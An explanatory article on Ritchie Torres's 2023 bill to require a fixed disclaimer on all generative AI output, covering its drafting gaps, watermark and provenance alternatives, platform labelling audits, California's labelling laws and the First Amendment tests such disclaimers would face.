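# The debate over Ritchie Torres's proposal to put a disclaimer on all AI output

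## The bill of June 2023 and the questions it left open

Generative AI is software, best known through ChatGPT, that produces text, pictures, sound, video or program code on request. Its output can pass for human work, and since 2023 legislators in the United States and elsewhere have proposed that it carry a notice of its origin. One of the shortest proposals was the *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (H.R. 3831), which Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 5, 2023. It would have put the same sentence on everything generative AI produces: "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence."

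The bill died in committee, but people still disagree about the idea behind it, a blanket disclaimer (the same visible notice on every output, whatever its content or use).

Torres wanted a visible label, a notice that people can see or hear without a tool. Much of the later debate concerns two other methods. A watermark is a pattern that a detector can find, hidden in the content's pixels, sound or wording. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that documents how the file was made and edited; the main standard is C2PA. *AI Disclosures* (Mckernon and Cheng, 2024) illustrates the difference between a visible label and a watermark with OpenAI's image generators. DALL-E 2 put five coloured squares in the corner of each picture, which were easy to see and remove. OpenAI planned an invisible watermark for DALL-E 3.

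### What Torres wanted from it

Torres was worried mainly about deception. In a statement in Nextgov's *New bill proposes warning labels to AI-generated material*, he called AI a potential "weapon of mass disinformation, dislocation and destruction", and saw danger in regulating either too little or too much. A month earlier, as Fox News noted in its coverage of the bill, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had gone viral and apparently caused a brief dip in the stock market. A presidential campaign was also getting under way. "The simplest place to start is disclosure," Torres said, though he conceded that it was "by no means a magic bullet". According to Axios' *Scoop*, the first report on the bill, an aide said the plan was to get the bill's "nuts and bolts" into a larger legislative package.

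Later evidence on the bill's aim of curbing disinformation is not encouraging. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites the bill among the proposals it set out to test. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it made no detectable difference to how far their views moved. The gap between labelled and unlabelled messages was about a tenth of a point (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

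That result is about persuasion, however, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages. A label could still do more against something like the Pentagon picture, which deceives people because they take it for a photograph.

### The text and its penalties

The bill's operative part is a single sentence requiring that "Generative artificial intelligence shall include on any output" the disclaimer, and the rest is enforcement. Taken literally, this places the duty on the software, but somebody has to answer for it. The two obvious candidates are the provider, meaning the company that supplies the AI system, and the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses it to produce or publish something. The enforcement clause penalises "any person who violates" the requirement, but the requirement itself doesn't mention a person. Holistic AI's *AI Disclosure Act of 2023*,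 a commentary from a company that sells AI compliance services, identifies the offenders as "those using generative AI without this disclaimer", which sounds like deployers and would favour providers. The U.S. Senate's later *AI Labeling Act of 2026* avoids the problem by placing its labelling duty on "each provider".

Torres's bill defines neither "generative artificial intelligence" nor "output". It has no exemptions or size threshold, so the same rule would apply to a student's hobby chatbot and to ChatGPT. It does not require a machine-readable mark (a signal, such as a watermark or provenance record, that software can read) or prohibit removing the disclaimer. It also does not specify where the disclaimer should appear, how large it should be, or whether it must be read aloud in an audio clip. A court would apply the statute rather than Torres's press statement, which, Nextgov reported,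 promised a rule for every medium, from written text to video.

The penalties were stiff for so loose a duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, ordinarily has to show that a practice is unfair or deceptive, meaning likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The bill would have treated a missing disclaimer as a breach of an FTC trade regulation rule, so the agency could have sued in federal court for civil penalties without having to show that the omission misled anybody. To win these penalties, the FTC must still prove that the violator knew the act broke the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply such knowledge (FTC, 2025). It can also seek redress for injured consumers without proving such knowledge.

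*Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), in the online Code of Federal Regulations, sets the maximum at $53,088 per violation. That figure still applies in 2026 because a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data needed for the usual inflation adjustment. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the old amounts. The bill doesn't define "output", so it is unclear what counts as one violation. If every unlabelled reply counts, a thousand replies would expose a company to a theoretical maximum of about $53 million. A court would be unlikely to impose a penalty close to that, but a compliance department would have to plan for it.

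The bill covered "any output" of AI, but the FTC's reach is narrower than that. Holistic AI assumed that the bill would apply to any entity engaged in commerce, including banks, which seems mistaken. The bill gave the FTC the same jurisdiction it has under its founding statute, and the FTC's overview of that statute lists banks, federal credit unions and common carriers as exceptions. The overview also describes the corporations it covers as businesses run for the profit of their owners or members. If the duty fell on deployers, a campaign committee might well have escaped it, even though supporters defended the bill partly as protection for elections.

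### Three ordinary uses

Axios listed four things that federal agencies would have to work out: how often a disclaimer should appear, how to prevent its removal, how to tell generative AI from kinds of AI that need no disclosure, and how to treat content that a person and an AI make together. The bill has no rule against a user deleting the disclaimer before posting. The other three questions get harder when the bill is applied to everyday activities.

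The bill's text does not settle whether an output is a single reply or a whole conversation, and either reading is defensible. A person planning a holiday might get twenty replies from a chatbot. If each reply is an output, that person sees the nine-word disclaimer twenty times, despite knowing from the start that a chatbot was answering. If the whole conversation is one output, a single notice at the top is enough, but someone who copies the seventh reply into a travel forum leaves the notice behind, and the forum's readers are the ones who could have used it.

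The bill does not define generative AI, so it is unclear whether it covers email software that offers to finish a sentence with "for your patience". *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 American and European bills and laws on labelling AI content, some of which scope AI as tools that "use predictive algorithms to create new content", including text. Autocomplete fits that description rather well. Under such a definition, the email would need a disclaimer three times as long as the suggested phrase. Worse, the recipient would read that "this output" came from artificial intelligence, when a person wrote all but three words of it. Some bills in the collection cover content that AI generated "in whole or in part". That wording would settle whether the rule applies to the email, but the notice would still be inaccurate, because Torres fixed its wording and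 did not allow for "in part".

Program code raises a more mundane difficulty, because a plain English sentence dropped into a source file will usually stop the program from running. The tool would have to write the disclaimer as a comment, which the computer ignores, and some common data formats do not allow comments. If a programmer then rewrites half the file, the comment becomes wrong in the same way as the notice on the email. AI-generated code was already common in 2023, when a Microsoft executive reported that 40% of the code developers were checking in to GitHub, the company's code-hosting site, was "AI-generated and unmodified", according to Axios' *Labeling won't solve AI's problems*.

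The problems with the chat and the code file look fixable with simple drafting changes. The bill could count a conversation as one output and accept a comment as a label. Such changes probably wouldn't fix the problem with the email, because the wording of the disclaimer covers only one kind of authorship.

### What people said about it

Few people reviewed the bill itself. Scholars have tended to cite it in work on other subjects, such as *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024), which is about the European Union's rules. The most prominent reaction came from Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on information technology. She told Fox News that "this particular bill may not be the best solution" but that a disclaimer would help users "make informed decisions" about what they read and watch, especially in politics. She did not say what a better solution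 would be. The law firm Mintz, in *New AI Disclosure Bill and AI Strategic Plan Update*, seems right to have taken her comments as qualified bipartisan support for the concept of a mandatory disclaimer, "if not the AI Disclosure Act itself".

Holistic AI also welcomed the bill as an important step towards transparency, but pointed out that it defined neither AI nor generative AI. Other bills share this omission. Fábrega and colleagues found six bills that never define AI.

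Mckernon and Cheng, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, used the bill as their example of a labelling law in an assessment of mandatory labels in general. They considered labels simple and inexpensive for developers to add. They also expected grey areas, because AI is now built into creative tools such as Photoshop, which can "uncrop" a picture by inventing what lies beyond its edges, and people using such tools may be unable to tell whether they are complying. Most of the expense would be in deciding when the disclaimer is required. The grey areas would also have made enforcement harder for the FTC, which can collect penalties only from violators who knew, or should have known, that they were breaking the rule.

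In November 2023 Axios took the point about mixed work much further. It criticised blanket labelling in general, in response to President Biden's executive order on AI and a Senate labelling bill, and did not discuss H.R. 3831. The article conceded that an essay written entirely by a chatbot is easy to label. But it said that people increasingly use AI to brainstorm, fill in an outline or touch up a draft, that every modern spell-checker is AI of a sort, and that photographers have used algorithms to sharpen and colour-correct for decades. Axios concluded that once AI plays some part in every creative tool, the label "will cease to have any meaning".

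This prediction is hard to fault for a label that any use of AI triggers, because a notice that appears on everything doesn't help people tell one thing from another. It is weaker as an argument against labels in general. Torres's bill doesn't distinguish a wholly synthetic video of a politician from a spell-checked letter, but a law could, for instance by covering only realistic depictions of events that never happened.

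### Could the FTC have filled the gaps?

Torres's office had an answer to such complaints. A spokesperson said, in The Hill's *Torres to introduce bill requiring disclosure of AI content*, that the office hoped the bill would be a "starting point" for a larger package and would defer to the FTC on how best to enforce it. Mintz concluded that the bill was apparently imprecise on purpose. Congress often states a duty and lets an agency work out the details, and an agency can revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a law.

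The bill refers three times to regulations "promulgated under" the disclaimer requirement, so Torres evidently expected some. But no clause tells the FTC to write them, lists what they should settle or sets a deadline. The bill also leaves open which procedure the FTC would follow. According to the FTC's overview, rules on unfair or deceptive practices under its own statute require hearings with limited cross-examination and a finding that the practice is prevalent, while rules under other statutes typically follow the ordinary procedure for federal agencies.

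If the FTC had gone ahead anyway, it could plausibly have defined generative AI to exclude spell-checkers, or decided that a conversation is one output. It would have had a much harder time exempting anything that was clearly an output, because the statute covers "any" output, and it could not have reworded the disclaimer. The problem of the half-human email would therefore have remained.

The bill also has no start date, so the duty would have applied from enactment, before any rule existed. Business groups object to this sequence. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce submission on a set of New York City bills, Tomkowitz (2026) argued that companies cannot judge their obligations or costs while the governing standards remain unwritten. The complaint is self-interested, but it is fair against Torres's draft. A House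 labelling bill of April 2026 avoids the problem by giving the FTC two years to write rules and starting the duties of AI application providers and platforms only 90 days after those rules take effect, S&P Global reported.

### What became of the bill

H.R. 3831 attracted one cosponsor, Daniel Goldman, another New York Democrat. Neither Mace nor any other Republican signed on. LegiScan's entry for the *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* shows that the House sent the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced and to the Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce four days later. No further action followed, and the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* entry in AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI legislation, marks it as "now defunct".

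Torres does not appear to have reintroduced the bill or spoken publicly about it since that Congress ended. Other members have taken up the subject. In April 2026, Rep. Foushee's office (2026) announced Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, as a partner in the House bill with the two-year deadline. Beyer had told Axios in 2023 that a series of small AI bills stood a better chance than a sweeping one. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, has proposed studying disclosure first. *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices* (2026), a June press release from her office, describes a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluate how and when companies should tell users that they are dealing with an AI system.

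## Label removal and the turn to watermarks and provenance records

A visible disclaimer survives only if the people who share the content keep it. A chatbot reply copied into a travel forum loses its notice, and cropping a picture can remove a label in its corner. Torres's bill did not require a machine-readable backup.

From late 2023 the debate moved towards such backups. In September Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska introduced the *Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act* (S. 2765), which would have required watermarks on AI material that impersonates people or passes as original work. The bill died in committee. A few months later *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, rated visible labels and spoken warnings "low" as a remedy for undisclosed AI content. It rated machine-readable marks "fair", provided that good detectors exist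 to read them. The ratings are expert judgements, but they show that opinion was moving towards machine-readable marks.

### Marking text

Text is the hardest medium to mark, because a copied sentence is separated from its file. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called text "nearly technically impossible to watermark". That judgement now looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, watermarks their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

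A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. If a sentence about the weather has reached "cold and", then "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and a random number normally determines which one the model picks. The watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, and neither word becomes more common overall. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation for each word, compare the results with the text and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved.

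Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. Suppose, as an idealised case, that a passage has 20 points where two words are equally good, and the key decides between them. Someone writing without the key would match all 20 choices about once in a million tries. With only three such points, one writer in eight would match them all by luck. Light editing usually leaves the watermark readable for the same reason. If an editor scrambles half of 100 such choices, about 75 will still match, and the odds against at least that many matching by chance are more than a million to one.

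The method works poorly where there is little choice of wording. Only one word can correctly complete the title of Newton's *Principia*, and much program code is just as fixed. A complete rewrite removes the watermark. Even a clear positive result shows only that Claude probably wrote or heavily edited the text at some point. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote it, because it could have come from another company's model, which would use a different key.

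Mixed authorship causes less trouble for watermarks than for Torres's fixed sentence, which would have misdescribed it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a human draft could leave an AI signature in it. That is unlikely if Claude only checks the punctuation, since nearly all the words remain the person's own. The worry is justified for translations because Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries the mark even though the ideas are somebody else's.

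The readers a disclaimer is meant to inform get little from this directly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has opened its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to businesses that must check their own output, though it plans to widen access. For now, someone reading that travel forum would have to rely on one of the groups with access.

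### Marking pictures and files

An image watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels. The generator adjusts many of them by amounts too small to see, and a matching detector later looks for the pattern. Because the mark is part of the picture, it can survive copying that destroys anything merely attached to the file. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024), a critique from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, points out that too much hidden data degrades the content, which limits how much a watermark can hold. It also objects that each company can use its own scheme, so a user needs a different tool for each.

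*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the parts of a C2PA record. The software or camera that makes a file writes a set of statements, called a manifest, about where the file came from, what edits it went through and whether AI was involved. It ties the statements cryptographically to that file and signs them with a digital certificate. Anyone with a compatible checker can read the statements, see who signed them and find out whether the file has changed since. In October 2023, the Leica M11-P became the first consumer camera to create these records.

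A provenance record is far more informative than a watermark, but it is also easier to lose. Most ways of uploading a file, and many ordinary ways of copying one, discard the record, so no one can tell from a missing record whether AI made the file. An intact record doesn't prove that the content is true either, since a genuine photograph of a staged scene could have a flawless one. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA describes a file's history, whereas authenticity concerns whether the file truthfully represents events.

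Real work can also be marked as AI-generated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in a bill analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), that someone could add an AI watermark to a real photograph to discredit it. The photographer might have trouble undoing the damage. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that 13 platforms state that they label AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their own work is labeled by mistake.

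### Do the platforms read the marks?

Hidden marks help ordinary readers only if software turns them into visible labels. On social media, the platforms' software has to do this, and outsiders have tested it several times. In 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

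In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, then ran a smaller test with a wider range of tools. They prompted ten popular generators for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street. Of the 17 files this produced, 15 had a machine-readable signal. They uploaded the files to four platforms on September 21, 2026 and checked for labels a day later.

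| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |

In September, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram's apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the mix of tools changed and the later sample was tiny. Performance is also erratic. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that YouTube had correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in the March audit. In September, YouTube failed to label the one OpenAI video it received.

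Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to check which marks remained. The platforms had stripped most of the original provenance signals, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read had survived. This is encouraging for watermarks, at least against the routine processing that platforms apply to every upload. The researchers also found SynthID, Google's watermark, in files from OpenAI and Runway, so the need for a separate detector for each company may be easing.

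Deliberate evasion is a harder test for detectors. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one of those.

### The case against making labels compulsory

Lisinska and Castro base their argument partly on this weakness. They discuss compulsory labels in general, mainly watermarks, and their survey of laws and proposals covers the Ricketts bill but not Torres's. They argue that people can remove marks, or avoid them by using an open model (one that users can download and alter) or a tool from a country with no labelling law. The lack of a watermark therefore doesn't guarantee that a person made something.

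Their other argument, which would hold even if watermarks could not be removed, is that the harms that worry legislators don't depend on how the content was made. A voice impersonator can fake a recording without AI, and a human author can write a misleading article. A fake sexual image humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. An accurate report written with AI may also lose readers' trust because of its label.

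The alternative proposal is for voluntary provenance records on all content, whether made by people or AI, along with media-literacy campaigns and laws aimed at particular harms. Its strongest part is its reasoning about incentives. Swindlers want to remove labels that expose their fakes, while news photographers want to keep their records attached, and losing one does little harm. But photographers depend on platforms that discard honest records along with the rest. Until the platforms stop doing this, a voluntary scheme will have much the same gaps as a compulsory one.

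EPIC has similar doubts but favours regulation. Villegas Bravo, who discussed only content, not chatbots, calls disclosures "severely limited" and says they do nothing about biased or inaccurate output. She sees two modest benefits in them, which are that they alert viewers and leave evidence for someone who has to prove in court that a video is fake. Alerting viewers requires a visible label, because the average viewer won't inspect a file's metadata, while preserving evidence requires something that stays attached. Villegas Bravo therefore wants regulators to require both. She also wants the label to specify which part is synthetic, since an advertisement with an AI-made jingle is quite different from one in which the people are deepfakes.

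EPIC and the Center for Data Innovation disagree less than they seem to. The Center's Lisinska and Castro would themselves require political campaigns to disclose materially deceptive media that they knowingly distribute, regardless of how it was made. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the use of AI should trigger a disclosure requirement.

Supporters of a broad duty can reply that a label, like a lock, doesn't have to be unbeatable as long as it makes deception harder. This argument has some merit, because many misleading pictures spread through people who don't know they are fake and have no reason to tamper with them. An automatic label would reach those people's followers. The 36 labels in the September test went to files that nobody had tried to disguise.

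The results were worse for higher-stakes subjects. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and only 14 of these carried a platform's AI label. The figures can't show whether the creators of the other 29 had removed a mark or used a tool that adds none, or whether the platform had missed them. The median view count was 160,000 across all the deepfakes in the study for which counts were available.

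Labels make some frauds hardly any harder to commit. Alan Kyle, a policy specialist, describes several in Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*. In one, a finance worker in Hong Kong sent $25 million to thieves after a video call with AI-generated colleagues. Nobody in the middle of such a call is going to upload it to a detection website, and the thieves would not have chosen to add a label. The lock comparison seems fair for casual deception on a platform that checks for marks, but weak for a determined fraudster.

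### How California dropped the visible label

Kyle was writing about SB 942, a 2024 California bill. An early version, much like Torres's plan, would have required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a conspicuous visible disclosure on the images, text, video and audio their systems generated. Kyle called both the mandatory disclosure and its extension to text unworkable.

By June 2024 both were gone. The Assembly committee explained in its analysis that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale". Providers now had to offer users the option of a visible label, while the hidden label, which the committee considered "more important by far", stayed compulsory. The hidden label had to convey the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Tom Kemp, who helped draft the bill, told a hearing that the changes had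 met many of the opponents' concerns, and apparently quoted Kyle as a satisfied critic, although Kyle was not satisfied. The bill still required each provider to offer a free detection tool, but each tool needed to recognise only its own company's output, so a suspicious user might have to try dozens of them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 942 in September 2024, with a start date of January 1, 2026. A second law, AB 853, postponed that to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large online platforms from January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The state rewrote the act less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000, enacted on September 30 with immediate effect, abolished even the duty to offer a visible label. It kept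 the requirement for a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and extended the law to smaller providers by removing the million-user threshold. Providers may now rely on a suitable third-party tool to check for marks, which could spare users some of the searching that Kyle predicted.

In under three years, California thus went from a compulsory visible label on both text and pictures to no visible-label duty for AI providers. Its reason for leaving out text looks weaker now that Anthropic is watermarking text worldwide. The state has also moved towards provenance records for all content, as Lisinska and Castro wanted, but through legal requirements, which under AB 853 also apply to makers of cameras and other recording devices.

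### How readers respond

Even a label that stays on can mislead people. A 2024 New York University experiment tested disclaimers on campaign advertisements. According to ALEC's *Free Speech Concerns with Legislation Regulating Use of AI* (2025), a commentary from a group that opposes many such laws, participants found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their advertisements carried an AI disclaimer, and rated the advertisements as less accurate. Ratings fell whether the advertisement used AI to deceive or for something harmless.

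Villegas Bravo responds to such findings by arguing that if people trust a manipulated advertisement less, the disclosure is "working as intended". That is persuasive for deceptive advertisements, but it doesn't explain why a candidate who used AI harmlessly should be trusted less too, and a general notice gives voters no way to tell the two apart. The specific labels she calls for would probably help more than the vague ones she defends.

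Distrust of the source also doesn't reliably make a message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues found that their AI label left persuasion unchanged. The newer research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review is mixed. Several studies find that labels help people recognise AI content and can counter misinformation. Others find that labels reduce belief in true claims, or that people engage less with labelled posts, which gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

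Some of these studies also report that labels increase belief in misleading AI content without them. In this "implied authenticity effect", readers who have seen labels on some AI content tend to assume that unlabelled content is real. The size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain, but it means that incomplete labelling can itself mislead readers. The 29 unlabelled deepfakes in the audit, for example, may have looked more credible because they appeared alongside labelled ones. A blanket disclaimer would avoid this problem if it reached all AI content, since a missing notice would then be good evidence of human work. But open models, foreign tools and platforms that fail to apply labels would leave gaps, and a rule that promised full coverage could make the unlabelled fakes more convincing.

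## The free-speech objection and its tests, 2024 to 2026

A disclaimer is most informative when it covers all AI content, but in the United States that breadth is also its main legal weakness. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. No court has ruled on H.R. 3831, which never became law, so the best guide to how it would fare in court is how judges have treated other disclosure laws.

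### Three tests for compelled speech

Courts distrust compelled speech because it takes away the speaker's choice of what to say and what to leave out. They don't automatically make an exception when the required statement is true. In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities.

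The government has more freedom to regulate speech when a business is selling something. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply, and the choice of test can decide the case.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court held that the state could require him to say so. The test allows the government to require a disclosure in commercial speech if the disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most laws they review under this test, including rules on country-of-origin labels for meat.

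Torres's sentence would probably pass in an advertisement made entirely by AI, because it is short and true and doesn't comment on the product's quality. New York already has a narrower rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers, as the Ethics and Journalism Initiative notes in *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*.

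*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres, which would have required a billboard reading "Choose Life" to carry a 29-word government statement. Lower courts have since extended the idea of controversy from political to scientific disputes. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite rulings against cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate.

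Torres's disclaimer should easily count as "uncontroversial", because whether a program wrote something is usually less contentious than whether a chemical causes cancer. Showing that it is "purely factual" is harder, because the fixed wording would be misleading on an email that a person mostly wrote, and a misleading disclosure doesn't qualify.

The middle test, *Central Hudson*, also covers commercial speech, and courts disagree about when to use it instead of *Zauderer*. The government must show that its interest is substantial, that the rule directly advances it, and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. Preventing deception is a substantial interest. But the government would have difficulty showing that a disclaimer on "any output" is necessary, since that includes program code and holiday tips from a chatbot that nobody mistakes for a person. Challengers could also cite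 the persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues to dispute that a label directly advances the government's interest.

Outside commerce, a law that dictates what a speaker must say usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Torres's bill would have put the same disclaimer on novels, satire and political argument as on advertising. A novelist who drafts a chapter with AI isn't passing it off as a record of real events, so the disclaimer would prevent little deception. If the bill forced the novelist to publish it, a court would very probably find the bill unconstitutional as applied to the novel.

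The strength of the free-speech objection depends on who owes the duty to disclose, which the bill leaves vague. If the provider owes it, the disclaimer resembles a product notice. The company attaches it to a novelist's AI-generated draft, and the novelist can delete it before publication because the bill doesn't prohibit removal. That reading is much easier to defend in court, but the novel's readers may never see the disclaimer. If deployers such as the novelist owe the duty, readers do see the disclaimer, and the novelist has a strong constitutional complaint.

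### Whose speech is an AI output?

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answer whether it counts as the developer's speech, the user's, or nobody's. The paper is about regulating AI output in general, especially bans on AI companions for minors and on AI professional advice, and does not discuss Torres's bill.

Barthold's main argument is that people have a right to read a chatbot's answers even if no human wrote them. Barthold infers this from *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Postal Service withhold foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's right to receive the material. Barthold's second argument is that developers act as editors when they choose training data,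 set objectives and build guardrails. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court described social media companies' curation of their feeds as protected editorial activity.

Barthold also describes the opposing view. The mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a Character.ai chatbot sued the company, and in 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. Conway doubted that a human "expressive choice" lay behind the chatbot's words. She drew on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes such a choice when it leaves decisions to a language model. The case later settled. John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn go further in a 2026 essay, arguing that free speech is a natural right of human beings and that no business corporation, including an AI firm, should have it.

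The readers' rights argument is strong against a ban but weaker against a label. Someone who receives a chatbot's answer with nine extra words loses no information and, unlike Lamont, doesn't have to ask the government for it. The editing argument is more relevant, since a compulsory sentence changes the output of the developer's product. But the dispute matters less once a person adopts that output. A candidate who delivers an AI-written speech is speaking in the ordinary sense, and the First Amendment protects that speech whatever the chatbot's status.

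### The case against blanket labels, and the reply

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, has made the most direct case against blanket labels, though it was discussing state bills, not H.R. 3831. In *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, FIRE objects that Washington's HB 1170, Massachusetts's HD 1861, New York's SB 934 and Texas's SB 668 would require a digital disclaimer on nearly all AI-generated media without aiming at any specific problem. It accepts that the government may require factual disclosures in commercial speech to prevent consumer deception, but denies that this exception could cover a blanket rule. It adds that fraud and defamation are already illegal, whether or not AI is used.

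The point about scope applies at least as strongly to Torres's bill. Torres named disinformation as a problem in his public statements, but the bill's text isn't limited to it. FIRE also applies its objection to hidden marks, which Washington's bill would have required in images, video and audio. The objection seems less persuasive there, because a mark that no viewer notices doesn't interrupt anyone's message.

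In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), FIRE argued that some of the new state bills would turn developers and users into "government mouthpieces for views they may not hold". This overstates the problem for a disclaimer like Torres's, because the origin of a text is a fact, not a view. FIRE makes a better point in the same article when it says that compulsory notices telling people they are talking to a chatbot would cover many ordinary exchanges where nobody needs a warning.

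Defenders of labels can reply that a true statement of origin burdens speech very little, since speakers can still say everything they want and the audience gains a fact that helps it judge the message. A label also works at the moment of viewing, whereas a defamation suit may take years. Several legal scholars have defended disclosure on similar grounds, though for political deepfakes rather than all AI output. Paget (2024) argued that enforcing transparency is the best approach to synthetic media in political advertising. Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, reviewed state deepfake laws and found strong constitutional protection even for false political speech. In an interview for First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, both preferred mandatory labels to other restrictions.

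This defence works well for a realistic fake of a politician, where the label corrects a false impression, but it is less convincing for harmless uses. The New York University experiment suggests that a true label can reduce trust in even an honest candidate, and a blanket rule would have that effect where there is no deception to prevent.

### *Kohls v. Bonta*

In 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political parodies as "Mr. Reagan", used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement. California then passed AB 2839, which prohibited "materially deceptive" audio and video about candidates and elections. The law covered material that would seem authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such material could sue. The law allowed satire only if it was labeled as manipulated for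 purposes of satire or parody.

Under California's deepfake law, the label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in type at least as large as the largest used elsewhere in it, according to Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law in October 2024. The label would have covered the entire frame of Kohls's video and made it "almost unviewable", a phrase quoted in the Federalist Society's *California's War on Satire and a Victory for the First Amendment*.

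In the final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out particular subjects, viewpoints and speakers. It punished, for example, deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. California had cited fake robocalls in President Biden's voice that urged New Hampshire voters to stay home, and Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. But he found that the law was not the least restrictive means of protecting them. He suggested limiting it to provable falsehoods about when and where to vote, or to speech that actually causes voter interference. California's expert had warned that false content spreads too fast for governments to counter, but Mendez found that the state had not shown that alternatives such as crowdsourced fact-checking would fail.

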